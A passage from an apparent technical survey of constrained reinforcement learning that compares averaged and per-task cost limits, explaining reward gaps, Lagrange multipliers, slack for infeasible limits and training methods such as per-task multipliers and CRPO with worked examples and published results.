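In the examples so far, each extra unit of cost in a task brings the same extra reward. If later units bring less than the first few, the agent has a reason to spread its cost across tasks. Suppose the reward in each task is proportional to the square root of its cost, and is three times as high in the tenth task as in the others at the same cost. The best policy then has a cost of 5 in the tenth task and 5/9 in each of the others, because at these costs a slight increase would bring the same extra reward in every task. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the violation, but the tenth task's cost is still five times the limit.

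Having similar tasks helps spread the cost evenly mainly when rewards have diminishing returns. If ten identical tasks have square-root rewards, the best policy has a cost of 1 in each. If the tenth task's reward is 1% higher, its cost rises only to about 1.02. But if ten identical tasks have the straight-line rewards of the original example, every way of dividing the allowance earns the same average reward, so whether the agent learns an even policy or a concentrated one may depend on chance.

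Pandit and colleagues calculated the optimal multiplier for several limits in their experiments on choosing controllers. For the drone, it rose from 0.11 to 6.04 as the limit on average overshoot fell from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, so relaxing the limit slightly would improve the objective about 55 times as much at 0.5 cm as at 2 cm. For the building, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.34 as the limit on daily discomfort fell from 30 to 2 kelvin-hours (degrees outside the comfortable range, multiplied by hours). A steep rise could mean that allowing more overshoot or discomfort in any one context improves the objective less and less, which would spread violations across contexts. It could also mean that contexts differ and the agent first reduces violations where they help the objective least, which would concentrate the remaining violations in fewer contexts. Pooled multipliers aren't enough to tell which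 explanation is right.

A cap on the possible cost in each task limits the size of the violations, but not their number. If the fast behaviour in the ten-task example cost 1.5 instead of 10, no task could exceed the limit by more than 0.5. But the agent could use it all the time in six tasks and two thirds of the time in a seventh, which would put six of the ten tasks over the limit while the average still met it.

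A task-blind policy can't direct its cost to particular tasks. In the original example, it would have to use the fast behaviour equally often in every task, so its cost would be at most 1 in each. This protection depends on the fast behaviour costing the same in every task. If it cost 100 in one task and nothing in the other nine, a task-blind policy could use it in one episode out of ten and meet the average limit, but its cost in that task would be 10.

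### Concentration caused by poor learning

A trained policy can also have high costs in a few tasks because it has not learned to do them well. For example, an agent that keeps hitting the walls of a narrow corridor may gain nothing from the collisions, and better training should reduce them. In the ten-task example, by contrast, the policy incurs its high cost where doing so earns the most reward, so a better training algorithm would find the same concentrated policy more reliably.

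*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with training on several objectives at once. The gradients for different tasks may conflict, so that a step that improves one task makes another worse. They may also differ in size, so that the largest one dominates the update. For example, if one task's gradient would raise a parameter by 10 and another's would lower it by 2, the average raises it by 4, which is the wrong direction for the second task. Gu and colleagues note that such problems can hurt performance even when the weighted average is exactly the right objective.

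A designer can distinguish the two causes by looking for another policy that earns at least as much reward in the high-cost task at a lower cost. If one exists, the extra cost did not increase reward, and the problem lies in learning. If lowering the cost always means losing a lot of reward, the averaged objective favours the violation. They could test this by training a separate agent on that task alone with a stricter limit. Both causes may be present, since an agent that learns a task poorly may also accept too much cost in it.

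### Per-task costs in published experiments

Guan and colleagues report costs for each of nine simulated driving tasks, which combine three kinds of road with three levels of traffic. They define the problem as keeping the expected cost of every task within a limit, which is 25 in the main experiment. They compare their method, CDCP, with five others they adapted to handle several tasks and a cost limit. All six methods learn from recorded driving data.

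| Method | Mean cost over the nine tasks | Highest cost in any task | Tasks above 25 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCPQ | 0.62 | 1.21 | 0 | About −3 |
| CMTDD | 21.53 | 24.08 | 0 | 64 |
| MTCDT | 22.24 | 36.97 | 3 | 108 |
| CDCP | 23.06 | 25.21 | 1 | 270 |
| CMTDiff | 30.26 | 45.52 | 5 | 247 |
| MTCOptiDICE | 39.79 | 57.44 | 8 | 178 |

MTCDT, a transformer-based method, is the clearest case of an average that hides violations. Its mean cost is 2.8 below the limit of 25, but its costs on the three easy roads are 37.0, 33.2 and 30.8. Its average violation, which counts only the excess over the limit in each task, is 2.9. CDCP also meets the limit on average but exceeds it in one task, by only 0.21.

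The evidence for MTCDT is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Guan and colleagues trained each method three times, kept the best model from each run, and tested it on ten episodes. On the easy road with sparse traffic, the standard deviation of MTCDT's cost was 26.5, more than twice the excess over the limit. With so much variation, one or two bad runs could explain the result.

MTCDT's high costs also look more like a result of poor learning than a trade of safety for reward. On that same road, CDCP earned a reward of 326 at a cost of 25.2, while MTCDT earned 176 at a cost of 37.0. MTCDT also earned about 5 units of reward per unit of cost in all nine tasks, so its costs were not highest where each unit brought the most reward. This ratio uses totals, so it is only a rough guide to how much reward an extra unit of cost would have earned. Neither CDCP nor MTCDT relies on a single Lagrange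 multiplier, since both generate actions to match a target cost. MTCOptiDICE builds on a method that uses a multiplier, but it exceeds the limit even on average.

Guan and colleagues report only averages over the nine tasks for limits of 0, 20 and 30. With a limit of 20, CDCP's average cost was 19.93. For every task to meet that limit, all nine costs would have to lie between about 19.4 and 20. This is unlikely, because the tasks' costs ranged from 18.75 to 25.21 with a limit of 25.

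*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a single multiplier. The system trains a robot arm to follow written instructions without touching obstacles, using a video model to predict the outcome of each attempt. Each update to the multiplier uses the average cost of 16 simulated attempts at one instruction, and the updated multiplier carries over to the next. At the chosen checkpoint, the mean predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2.

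In tests on 16 tasks, the share of episodes without a collision ranged from 34% for putting a chocolate pudding in a basket to 96% for putting a bowl in a drawer. After this training, the average across the tasks rose from 64% to 73%, but the share did not improve in five of them. In four of those five, it was already above 80%. In the fifth, putting a soup tin and a box of cheese in a basket, it went from 38% to 36%, so most episodes of that task still had a collision despite the higher average.

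These results don't show whether any task exceeded its limit. The limit applies to the mean of the 16 highest predicted contact probabilities in an attempt, and *SafeDojo* doesn't report this mean for each task. The multiplier may also have been far from its final value, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, raising the initial multiplier from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 58% to 26%. The initial value should have mattered much less if the multiplier had had time to settle.

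*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports large differences between tasks, this time for simulated household robots. Its limits apply to kinds of cost and not to individual tasks, so the costs of a particular task can't be classified as violations. After training, the average cost was 0.37 for picking up an object, 1.85 for finding one, and 8.08 for fetching one, which involves both finding it and picking it up. Fetching also had the lowest success rate, at 64%, compared with 93% for picking up and 87% for finding. This suggests that difficulty is the main cause, since an agent that was trading safety for reward should do well in the task where it incurs the most cost.

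None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a single penalty weight for all tasks. That would require training the same algorithm on the same tasks with an average limit and with per-task limits, then comparing the cost in each task over many runs. The published tables confirm that an average can hide tasks above the limit, but the argument that an averaged limit causes such violations is mainly mathematical.

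### When pooling is right

An average limit is the right choice if only the total harm matters and a unit of cost does the same harm wherever it occurs. For example, the effect of carbon dioxide emissions on the climate depends on their total. If the costs in the ten-task example were tonnes of carbon dioxide, the concentrated policy and the even one would do the same damage, but the concentrated policy would earn a reward of 3.0 instead of 1.2. A separate limit for each task would give up that extra reward without reducing the harm. Applying the same penalty per tonne in every task is then an advantage, because it directs emissions to where they earn the most reward, as a carbon tax does.

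Pandit and colleagues mention advertising budgets as one use of constrained bandits, and money saved on one advertisement can pay for another. They also note that the average version of their method needs only a policy that is safely within the limit on average, while the per-context version needs one for every context. An average limit can therefore be usable even when some task has no policy that meets the limit on its own.

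Their building experiment is less clear. The limit is an average of 10 kelvin-hours of discomfort a day, which allows the building to be one degree too cold for ten hours every day. It also allows nine comfortable days and one with 100 kelvin-hours, when the building is more than four degrees too cold around the clock. The total is the same, but most occupants would probably find the single very cold day worse. If different people use the building on different days, those who were cold don't benefit from the comfortable days.

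Pooling is even harder to justify for collisions. If a robot hits someone in one building, avoiding collisions in nine others doesn't help that person. Similarly, a language model's harmless answer to one user doesn't undo a harmful answer to another.

Whether a policy meets a pooled limit also depends on how often each task occurs. If the tenth task in the example grew from 10% to 30% of all episodes, the average cost of the concentrated policy would rise from 1 to 3 even though its behaviour had not changed. Even for emissions, the designer would then have to recalculate the policy to stay within the budget.

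## What the per-task requirement costs in reward

A per-task constraint rules out some policies that an average constraint allows, so it either lowers the best achievable reward or leaves it unchanged. The reward gap is the difference:

reward gap = R*_avg − R*_task

R*_avg is the highest average reward of any policy whose average cost is at most d, and R*_task is the highest average reward of any policy whose cost is at most d in every task. In the ten-task example from the previous section, the per-task requirement lowers the highest average reward from 3.0 to 1.2, a loss of 1.8, or 60%.

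Per-task limits can lead to less reward than an average limit for three reasons. One task can't use the allowance that another leaves unused. An agent that can't tell which task it is in has to act as if it were always in the most dangerous one. And in some tasks, there may be no policy that meets the limit, or only policies that earn very little reward. A designer who finds a large gap in reward should identify the cause before loosening any limits, because better sensors can close a gap caused by not knowing the task, but not one caused by unused allowances.

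### Lost pooling

With a limit of 1 in every task, the agent in the ten-task example has to spread its cost evenly, so it earns an average reward of only 1.2. The gap between this and the reward under the average constraint equals the limit multiplied by the difference between the best task's reward per unit of cost (3) and the average across tasks (1.2). This holds whenever reward rises in proportion to cost and the agent can use the whole cost allowance in the best task.

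The gap is therefore small when tasks offer similar rewards for the same cost. In the earlier variant with a reward of 10.1 in the tenth task, the gap is only 0.009. Diminishing returns also shrink the gap. In the square-root version of the example, the averaged optimum is about 1.34 and the per-task optimum is 1.2, so the per-task limit lowers the reward by about a tenth.

Requirements between the average and the per-task constraint give different results on the same ten tasks:

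| Requirement | Best average reward | Average cost | Highest cost in any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| At most one task in ten above 1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| CVaR over the worst half at most 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| CVaR over the worst fifth at most 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Every task at most 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |

With CVaR over the worst half, the five highest costs can add up to at most 5. Putting all 5 in the tenth task earns a total of 15, while a cost of 1 in every task earns 12, so the best policy concentrates its cost. With CVaR over the worst fifth, the two highest costs can add up to at most 2. Concentrating them earns only 6, so spreading the cost evenly is better. The best policy changes from concentrated to even at a worst share of 40%, but this threshold depends on the rewards. If the fast behaviour earned more than 90 in the tenth task, the best policy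 under the worst-fifth rule would have a cost of 2 there and none elsewhere.

Letting one task in ten exceed the limit gives a higher average reward than the average constraint does. The agent always uses the fast behaviour in the exempt task, where cost is unlimited, and uses the full allowance in the other nine. Adding the reckless behaviour described earlier would raise the average reward to 30.9 and the cost in the exempt task to 100.

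### Not knowing the task

Suppose there are again ten equally likely tasks with a cost limit of 1, but the fast behaviour now earns a reward of 1 in every task. Its cost is 10 in one task and 0 in the other nine. The safe behaviour has no reward and no cost.

| | Average limit | Per-task limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task-aware policy | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Task-blind policy | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Under the average limit, either policy can use the fast behaviour all the time, because its average cost is then exactly 1. Under the per-task limit, the task-blind policy can use the fast behaviour in only one episode out of ten, since any episode might be in the dangerous task. The task-aware policy has to limit the fast behaviour only in the dangerous task, so it earns 1 in each of the other nine tasks and 0.1 in that one, for an average of 0.91.

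The task-blind policy's reward gap is 0.9. Telling the agent its task would recover 0.81 of that, so nine tenths of the reward that seems lost to safety is lost because the agent doesn't know its task. The remaining 0.09 comes from lost pooling. A designer could fill in the same table for a real system by training four agents, one for each combination of task label (given or withheld) and limit (average or per-task).

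An agent may not need a task label if it can identify the task early in the episode. Suppose the dangerous task's cost of 10 builds up evenly over ten stages, and the agent can observe it. The agent can go fast in the first stage and switch to the safe behaviour if it incurs any cost. In the dangerous task, it then incurs a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 0.1, so its average reward across tasks is 0.91, the same as a task-aware policy's. But if the whole cost comes from a single event, such as a fall down a staircase, the agent identifies the task too late to avoid that cost.

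*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) builds this kind of inference into the definition of safety. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each task, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Each combination of physical state and belief has a safety value, which is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. If any cost counts as unsafe in the hidden-task example, always going fast has a safety value of 0.9 when all ten tasks are equally likely. The value rises to 1 once the agent has ruled out the dangerous task and falls to 0 once it is sure it is in that task, although its physical state may be the same in all three cases. The safety value accounts for later observations, so an agent that maximises it also has a reason to look for harmless ways to identify the task. Exact beliefs are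 usually too hard to compute, so a neural network estimates them from the agent's recent experience.

This safety value is an average over tasks, weighted by the agent's belief. A policy that always fails in one task out of a hundred and never fails in the others has a value of 0.99 at the start. Requiring a high value therefore doesn't guarantee safety in every task, at least until the agent has identified its task.

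Ni and Kamgarpour take a more cautious approach. Their agent starts an unknown task with a policy that is safe in every task, then mixes in more rewarding policies as it gathers evidence. It therefore gives up the most reward at the start and less as it learns.

### Tasks that cannot meet the limit

Tasks are simultaneously feasible if a single policy meets the constraint in all of them. A task-aware policy can do this whenever each task has some policy within its limit, because the agent can switch between these policies. That condition isn't enough for a task-blind policy. Suppose a robot has to take either the left or the right corridor, with a limit of 1 expected collision. In nine buildings, the left corridor is clear and the right one causes 4 collisions, and in the tenth building it is the other way round. Each building has a safe route, but a robot that can't recognise the building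 would have to go left at least 75% of the time to be safe in the nine buildings and at most 25% of the time to be safe in the tenth. Always going left would still satisfy an average limit of 1, because it causes 0.4 collisions on average across the ten buildings.

If no policy can meet the limit in one task, no policy can meet the per-task constraint. Suppose that, in the original ten-task example, even the safe behaviour has a cost of 2 in one of the nine ordinary tasks. The best reward under the average constraint then falls from 3.0 to 2.4, because that task uses a fifth of the total allowance, while no policy meets the per-task constraint. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) give such a problem an optimal value of minus infinity, which would make the reward gap infinite.

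When a cost limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier rises at every training update because the cost never falls below the limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated agent that was constrained never to touch the ground, which it could not avoid doing. The multiplier grew without bound, the network that estimates future rewards and costs became unstable, and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded and prevented the collapse, but the agent still could not satisfy the constraint.

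*Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in supervised learning. It limits the model's loss on each training example instead of minimising the average loss, so each example plays the part of a task. In one experiment, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs had to get every training example exactly right, which was impossible because some photographs appeared twice with different ages. Although the limits apply to each example, the largest squared error on the training photographs was 0.87 with them and 0.37 with ordinary training. The average error was also higher with the limits. On CIFAR10, a set of small images to classify, the network could fit every training example, and the limits barely changed test accuracy, which was 92% or 93%, compared with 93% for ordinary training.

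A per-task limit may also greatly reduce reward if the task can barely meet it. In the drone experiment by Pandit and colleagues, even the safest choice of controller in every context overshoots by 0.44 cm on average. Tightening the limit on average overshoot from 2 cm to 1.75 cm raised the lowest achievable tracking loss from 0.116 to about 0.125. Tightening it further to 0.5 cm raised the loss to 0.292, an increase about four times as large per centimetre of tightening. The experiment limits the average, but a per-task limit that a task can barely meet leaves the agent just as little choice.

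A strict limit on one task can reduce reward on the others if the agent doesn't know which task it is in. If one ordinary task in the ten-task example had a limit of 0, a task-aware policy would lose only its reward on that task, and its average would fall from 1.2 to 1.1. A task-blind policy could no longer use the fast behaviour on any task, so its average would fall from 1.2 to 0.

### Remedies for infeasible limits

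The simplest remedy is to give the hard task its own limit, set slightly above the lowest cost that any policy can reach on that task. A limit at the minimum would leave no safety margin. The designer can estimate the minimum by training an agent on the task to minimise cost alone. The people affected by that task get weaker protection than everyone else, but the designer at least chooses how much weaker.

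Slack automates this choice. The constraint in task i becomes C_i ≤ d_i + s_i, with s_i ≥ 0, and the objective includes a penalty for each s_i. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* chooses each s_i so that the reward gained from slightly more slack equals the added penalty. In one experiment, a robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third, but no policy could meet the minimums. The policy trained without slack never monitored the third area, while the one trained with slack monitored all three.

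Depending on the form of the penalty on slack, the agent may also loosen limits that it could meet. Suppose the penalty in each task of the original example is s²/2. The first small amount of slack then adds almost no penalty, and the agent takes more until the penalty for an extra unit equals the reward for it. It ends up with a cost of 4 in the tenth task and 2 in each of the others, so all ten tasks are over the limit. If the penalty were instead a flat 4 per unit, the agent would not loosen any of these limits, since the highest reward per unit of cost is 3. In a task whose lowest possible cost was 2, it would use exactly the 1 unit of slack it needed.

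Ramirez and colleagues avoid the problem because their method has no reward to trade against the limits, so slack is zero whenever all the limits can be met. In the age experiment, the average squared error on new photographs was 0.38 with a suitable penalty on slack, 0.47 without slack, and 0.42 with ordinary training. The largest error on new photographs was 11.42 with slack, down from 12.39 without it but still slightly above the 11.11 from ordinary training.

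Relaxing per-task constraints, or giving them slack, usually hurts the hardest tasks. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) tested slack in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client's loss could exceed the average by only a small amount, so a few clients with unusual data could hold back everyone else. Slack went mainly to clients with many examples from the rarer classes. The paper ranked the clients by accuracy, once with slack and once without, and compared the accuracies at each rank. Across four settings, slack improved accuracy at 77% to 94% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points. The largest drop in each setting was between 9.1 and 23.3 points. This tradeoff may be acceptable when the harm is a few misclassified images, but it is a poor one if the few clients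 are those a safety limit was meant to protect.

Another remedy is to let the agent refuse the task. If refusing is harmless, the agent can meet the safety constraint on that task by refusing, though it earns no reward. However, the people who needed the task done go without it, and the agent has to recognise the task before starting it. Refused tasks should count as zero in the average reward, since leaving them out would make the reward gap look smaller than it is.

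A safe fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a simple controller, can work even when the agent doesn't know its task. Pandit and colleagues note that control systems usually have one. A fallback also puts a ceiling on the reward gap. Suppose the best policy under the average limit exceeds the limit by at most e in any task, and the fallback stays at least δ below it in every task. Using the fallback in a share e/(e + δ) of episodes, chosen at random, brings every task within the limit. The gap is therefore at most

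e/(e + δ) × (reward of the average-limit policy − reward of the fallback)

In the hidden-task example, e is 9, δ is 1 and the fallback earns nothing, so the ceiling is 0.9, which equals the task-blind policy's gap. The ceiling is less useful when the fallback is barely safe, because the share is then close to 1.

Some states have no safe option. For example, a car that is already too fast and too close to an obstacle will crash whatever it does. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the agent maximises reward from starting states where it can stay safe, and from the others it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation. The method gives each state its own multiplier and caps it, because the multiplier for a state with no safe option would otherwise grow without limit.

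The cap on the penalty weight has to be high enough to enforce the limits that the agent can meet. When Pandit and colleagues capped the weight at 0.1 in their building experiment, where the optimal multiplier was 0.31, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the limit.

### Using multipliers to decide which limits to revisit

With a separate limit in each task, the Lagrangian has a separate multiplier μ_i for each:

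L = Σ p_i R_i − Σ μ_i (C_i − d_i)

At the optimum, μ_i is the rate at which the best average reward rises as the designer loosens task i's limit. Ding and colleagues prove the general version of this result for constrained reinforcement learning. In the ten-task example, μ_i is 0.3 for the tenth task and 0.1 for each of the others. These multipliers account for the whole reward gap of 1.8, because raising the tenth limit from 1 to 10 adds 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 to the average reward and lowering the other nine limits to 0 subtracts 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

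Dividing μ_i by the task's probability gives the extra reward within that task from allowing one more unit of cost, here 3 in the tenth task and 1 in the others. A rare task can have a small μ_i because it hardly affects the average reward, even though its limit greatly reduces the reward for the people who depend on that task. If μ_i/p_i is the same positive number in every task and all the limits are equal, pooling the limits into one average constraint gains nothing, because that number can serve as the constraint's single multiplier and the per-task optimum is already the best policy under it.

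A task's multiplier puts an upper bound on how much reward can be gained by loosening that task's limit. Ding and colleagues prove that the best reward is a concave function of the limits, so each further unit of loosening adds at most as much as the one before. If the multiplier is 0.1, loosening the limit by 5 can add at most 0.5 to the average reward, and it may add much less. A small multiplier is therefore a good reason to leave a limit alone. If the multiplier is large, it is worth solving the problem again with a looser limit to see how much the reward improves.

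If a multiplier settles at a high value during training, this suggests that meeting the limit gives up a lot of reward. If it keeps rising at a steady rate, this suggests that no policy can meet the limit, although the agent may not have learned the task yet.

A high multiplier can also be a sign of faulty data. In the age experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, the photographs with the largest multipliers included a blurred image, an unusually old person, and a person who appeared more than once with different ages. Some had low errors by the end of training, so the final errors alone would not have revealed how hard they were to fit. The objective included no reward, so these multipliers measure only how hard a limit is to meet. In robotics, the faulty data might come from a sensor that reports collisions where there are none, in which case loosening the limit would be the wrong response.

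### Whether the price is worth paying

Ramirez and colleagues argue for individual limits using the example of a recommendation service. The company may care about average viewing time, but a user who gets irrelevant suggestions gains nothing from other users' good ones. Regulators may also require a minimum standard for every user, which an average can't ensure. The researchers don't claim that individual limits are better in general, and say that the right balance depends on the application. In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model, setting a limit for each pair of preferred and rejected answers left fewer pairs with a very high loss than ordinary training did, but also fewer with a very low loss.

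Others object that per-task limits on expected cost are still too weak. Yu and colleagues argue that a car must keep a safe distance at every moment, because a good average distance doesn't protect against a crash. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier meta-learning work. On this view, the reward lost by moving from an average to a per-task limit is only part of the reward that must be given up for safety.

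Research on slack is motivated by doubt about whether the limits were set well. Hounie and colleagues point out that designers often can't tell how much a requirement will reduce performance until they have solved the problem. If a limit of 5 collisions was a guess, and a limit of 6 would double the deliveries, keeping it at 5 makes little sense. This is a good reason to revise limits but a weaker reason to average them, because a designer can raise one task's limit openly and still enforce it.

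Measured losses can also overstate how much reward an agent must give up to satisfy its constraints. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent under several constraints, and it learned to satisfy all of them but failed completely at navigation, its main task. With an added constraint on task success, the agent met every constraint and also reached its goals. A good policy had therefore been possible under the original constraints, and the loss came from the training method. A designer who blamed the constraints might have loosened them unnecessarily.

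Even a true reward gap doesn't mean that every task loses. In the ten-task example, the per-task limit cuts the reward in the tenth task from 30 to 3 but raises it from 0 to 1 in each of the other nine. If each task serves different people, nine of the ten groups get more under the per-task limit, and the tenth loses reward that came from running at ten times the allowed cost. If one owner collects all the reward and only the total harm matters, the drop of 1.8 in average reward is a real loss. But if the cost is injuries to the people in the tenth building, the owner was never entitled to that part of the reward.

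## Training a policy to meet the limit in every known task

If an agent can tell its tasks apart and behave in each one independently, a designer can train a separate agent for each task, with its own limit and its own multiplier. Together these agents form the best policy under the per-task constraint. In practice, designers often train a single neural network on all the tasks, so that what it learns in one can help in another. A training step that lowers the cost in one task may then raise it in another, so the training method has to account for every limit at once.

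### One multiplier per task

The most direct method gives each limit its own multiplier μ_i, as in the Lagrangian of the previous section:

L = Σ p_i R_i − Σ μ_i (C_i − d_i)

Zeng and colleagues train a policy this way, with bounds on each task's reward instead of its cost. With the conversion from reward to cost given earlier, each iteration of their algorithm has three steps:

1. For every task, state s and action a, compute Q_i^R(s, a) and Q_i^C(s, a), the expected discounted reward and cost of taking that action and then following the current policy.
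2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(α Σ [p_i Q_i^R(s, a) − μ_i Q_i^C(s, a)]), where α is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Replace each μ_i by μ_i + η(C_i − d_i), or by the nearest value between 0 and a fixed cap.

Step 2 is a natural gradient step, which limits how far the policy's action probabilities move, rather than its parameters as in an ordinary gradient step. The cap in step 3 depends on the smallest safety margin among the tasks, so one task that can barely meet its limit raises the cap for all of them.

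In the ten-task example, a single multiplier settled at a value that left the tenth task at ten times the limit. Suppose instead that each task has its own multiplier μ, starting at 0, that η is 0.01, and that the agent finds the best policy after every update. In the tenth task, the fast behaviour is optimal as long as μ is below 0.3. Its cost of 10 raises μ by 0.09 per update, so after four updates μ is 0.36 and the agent switches to the safe behaviour. μ then falls by 0.01 per update until the fast behaviour becomes optimal again for a single update. The agent eventually uses the fast behaviour in one update out of ten, and the other nine tasks follow the same cycle around a multiplier of 0.1. Every task's cost averages 1 over training, although at any moment it is either 0 or 10.

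Zeng and colleagues prove bounds on the reward lost and the constraint violation, each averaged over K iterations. With exact Q values, the bounds shrink in proportion to K^(−1/2). When the Q values are estimated from samples, the rate slows to roughly K^(−1/6), so halving the bounds takes about 64 times as many iterations. The bounds for the sampled case also grow with the number of tasks N, in proportion to N^(5/4).

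These bounds count only the amount by which a task's cost exceeds the limit in each iteration, so slack in another task or iteration can't offset it. The bounds don't cover the last policy on its own, but a designer can use them by saving the policy from every iteration and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. Each task's expected cost is then the average over the saved policies, which exceeds the limit by at most the average violation. The sampled version also takes some random actions to make sure it tries everything, and the bounds don't cover the cost of those actions.

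Zeng and colleagues have to assume that the tasks differ only in their rewards. Without this assumption, even the problem of maximising the average reward with one policy generally lacks gradient domination, a property that rules out policies that are far from the best but that no small change can improve. The assumption excludes many practical cases, such as a robot that works on floors with different friction or in buildings with different layouts.

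The simulation has three mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. In each, the agent walks from one corner to another and can cross any of four bridges. The first bridge has a low penalty in the first maze, the second in the second, and the third in the third. In the other two mazes, each of these bridges has a penalty equal to half of the reward for reaching the target. The fourth bridge has a penalty of a tenth of that reward in every maze. The reward is 10 in the first maze, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third.

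A single policy has to be used in all three mazes. Without bounds, the best policy takes the third bridge, because the third maze's rewards dominate the average. That policy earns less than 5 in the first maze and less than 50 in the second. Zeng and colleagues set lower bounds of 5, 50 and 500, which make the fourth bridge the best choice. The average reward, excluding the penalty for ordinary moves, falls only from about 352 to 333. Their algorithm converged to this policy, while the same algorithm without bounds earned more reward but violated them. A policy that was given the task could take the low-penalty bridge in every maze and meet all the bounds, so the reward is lost because the single policy has no information about which maze it is in. The mazes were small enough to compute gradients exactly, so the simulation doesn't test the slower version of the algorithm, which uses samples.

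The method also works when the tasks are in separate places. Each robot trains in its own building, updates that building's multiplier, and averages its policy parameters with those of the robots it can communicate with. The bounds shrink at the same rates but are larger when the robots have fewer connections.

### When strong duality carries over

Multipliers can find the best constrained policy only if strong duality holds. It holds for a task-aware policy because the tasks can be combined into one larger CMDP, as described earlier. In that CMDP, each task has a separate cost signal, which equals the cost divided by p_i in that task's episodes and zero in all others. The expected value of this signal is C_i. The per-task limits are then ordinary limits on a single CMDP, and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues allows any finite number of those. Slater's condition requires one policy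 that meets every task's limit with a margin, and a task-aware agent has such a policy whenever each task's limit can be met with a margin separately.

Strong duality also holds for a task-blind policy if the tasks share their dynamics and starting states. The policy then has the same occupation measure in every task, and each task's reward and cost are linear in that measure. The maze problem therefore has no duality gap, even though it uses a single policy.

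If the dynamics differ between tasks, a task-blind policy without memory can perform worse than one would expect from the multipliers. Suppose a robot works equally often in two buildings, with a limit of 1 expected collision in each, and can't tell which building it is in. In the first building, turning left at the first junction leads to a second junction, while turning right leads into clutter that causes 2 collisions. At the second junction, the left path is clear and the right path causes 2 collisions. The second building is the mirror image of the first. Every delivery earns a reward of 1, regardless of the route. The robot can also stay at the entrance, which brings no reward and no collisions.

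If the robot tosses a coin once per episode and then turns either left twice or right twice, it has a clean run half of the time in each building. Its expected cost is 1 in both, and it earns the full reward of 1. A robot without memory has to toss a separate coin at each junction. The best it can do is a clean run a quarter of the time in each building, so its expected cost is 1.5. To meet the limits, it has to stay at the entrance in a third of its episodes, which reduces its reward to 2/3. The lowest upper bound from the multipliers is still 1. Training with multipliers would swing between "always left" and "always right", and the final policy would have 2 collisions in one of the buildings.

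Drawing a policy at random once per episode closes the gap under any dynamics. In every task, the expected reward and cost are then weighted averages of those of the individual policies, so the set of achievable results is convex. Giving the policy memory also closes the gap in this example, because a robot that reaches the second junction after a left turn must be in the first building. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that convexity can also fail when a limit has to hold under the worst of many possible dynamics.

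### Switching to the worst task

Another family of methods has no multipliers. *CRPO* (constraint-rectified policy optimisation; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) checks all the costs before every training step. If each cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, it saves the current policy and takes a step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it picks any cost that is too high and takes a step to lower it. At the end, it picks one of the saved policies at random.

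With one cost per task, a natural rule is to reduce the cost that most exceeds its limit. The proof allows any choice among the violated limits, so it covers this rule as long as the tasks form a single CMDP. In the ten-task example, an agent that starts with the safe behaviour everywhere first takes steps that raise reward, and these raise the cost fastest in the tenth task, where reward is highest. Once that task exceeds its limit, the next steps reduce only its cost, and then the agent goes back to improving the average reward.

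Xu and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Every saved policy had estimated costs within the tolerance, so choosing one at random mainly affects reward. They think the main advantage of switching over multipliers is that it responds faster. In the ten-task example, the multiplier kept the agent at zero cost for nine updates after each violation, while a switching method returns to improving reward as soon as the costs are back within the limit.

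Experiments with CRPO have had mixed results. It did better than a method with multipliers in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But in tests from *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, it struggled to meet the limit on two of the easier navigation tasks and violated it severely on harder ones. CRPO learned only from fresh data there, while several competitors reused old data, which may explain part of the difference. The agents in those tests learned one task at a time, so the results don't show how well switching works with many tasks.

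Gu and colleagues extend the method to several rewards. When all costs are within their limits, they look for a step that helps even the objective it helps least, while staying close to the weighted average of the gradients. When a cost is too high, they lower it as in CRPO. They prove that each cost exceeds its limit by at most a tolerance proportional to 1/√T. In most of their experiments they ignored the limits for the first 40 epochs of training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. They also tried a version that keeps rewarding low cost even when the policy is within the limit, reasoning that a policy right at the limit keeps crossing it and then has to give up reward to get back. On a simulated running robot, both versions balanced reward and safety better than CRPO.

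Switching works badly if a limit is impossible to meet. If one task's cost can't go below 2 and its limit is 1, every step from then on is aimed at lowering that cost, and the agent never improves its reward in any task. The rule also compares excesses across tasks, so it favors tasks whose costs are measured in larger numbers. Dividing each excess by the task's limit reduces this problem when the limits are on the same scale as the costs.

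### Penalising only the excess

A designer can also subtract a penalty for the positive part of each violation:

Σ p_i R_i − w Σ p_i (C_i − d_i)₊

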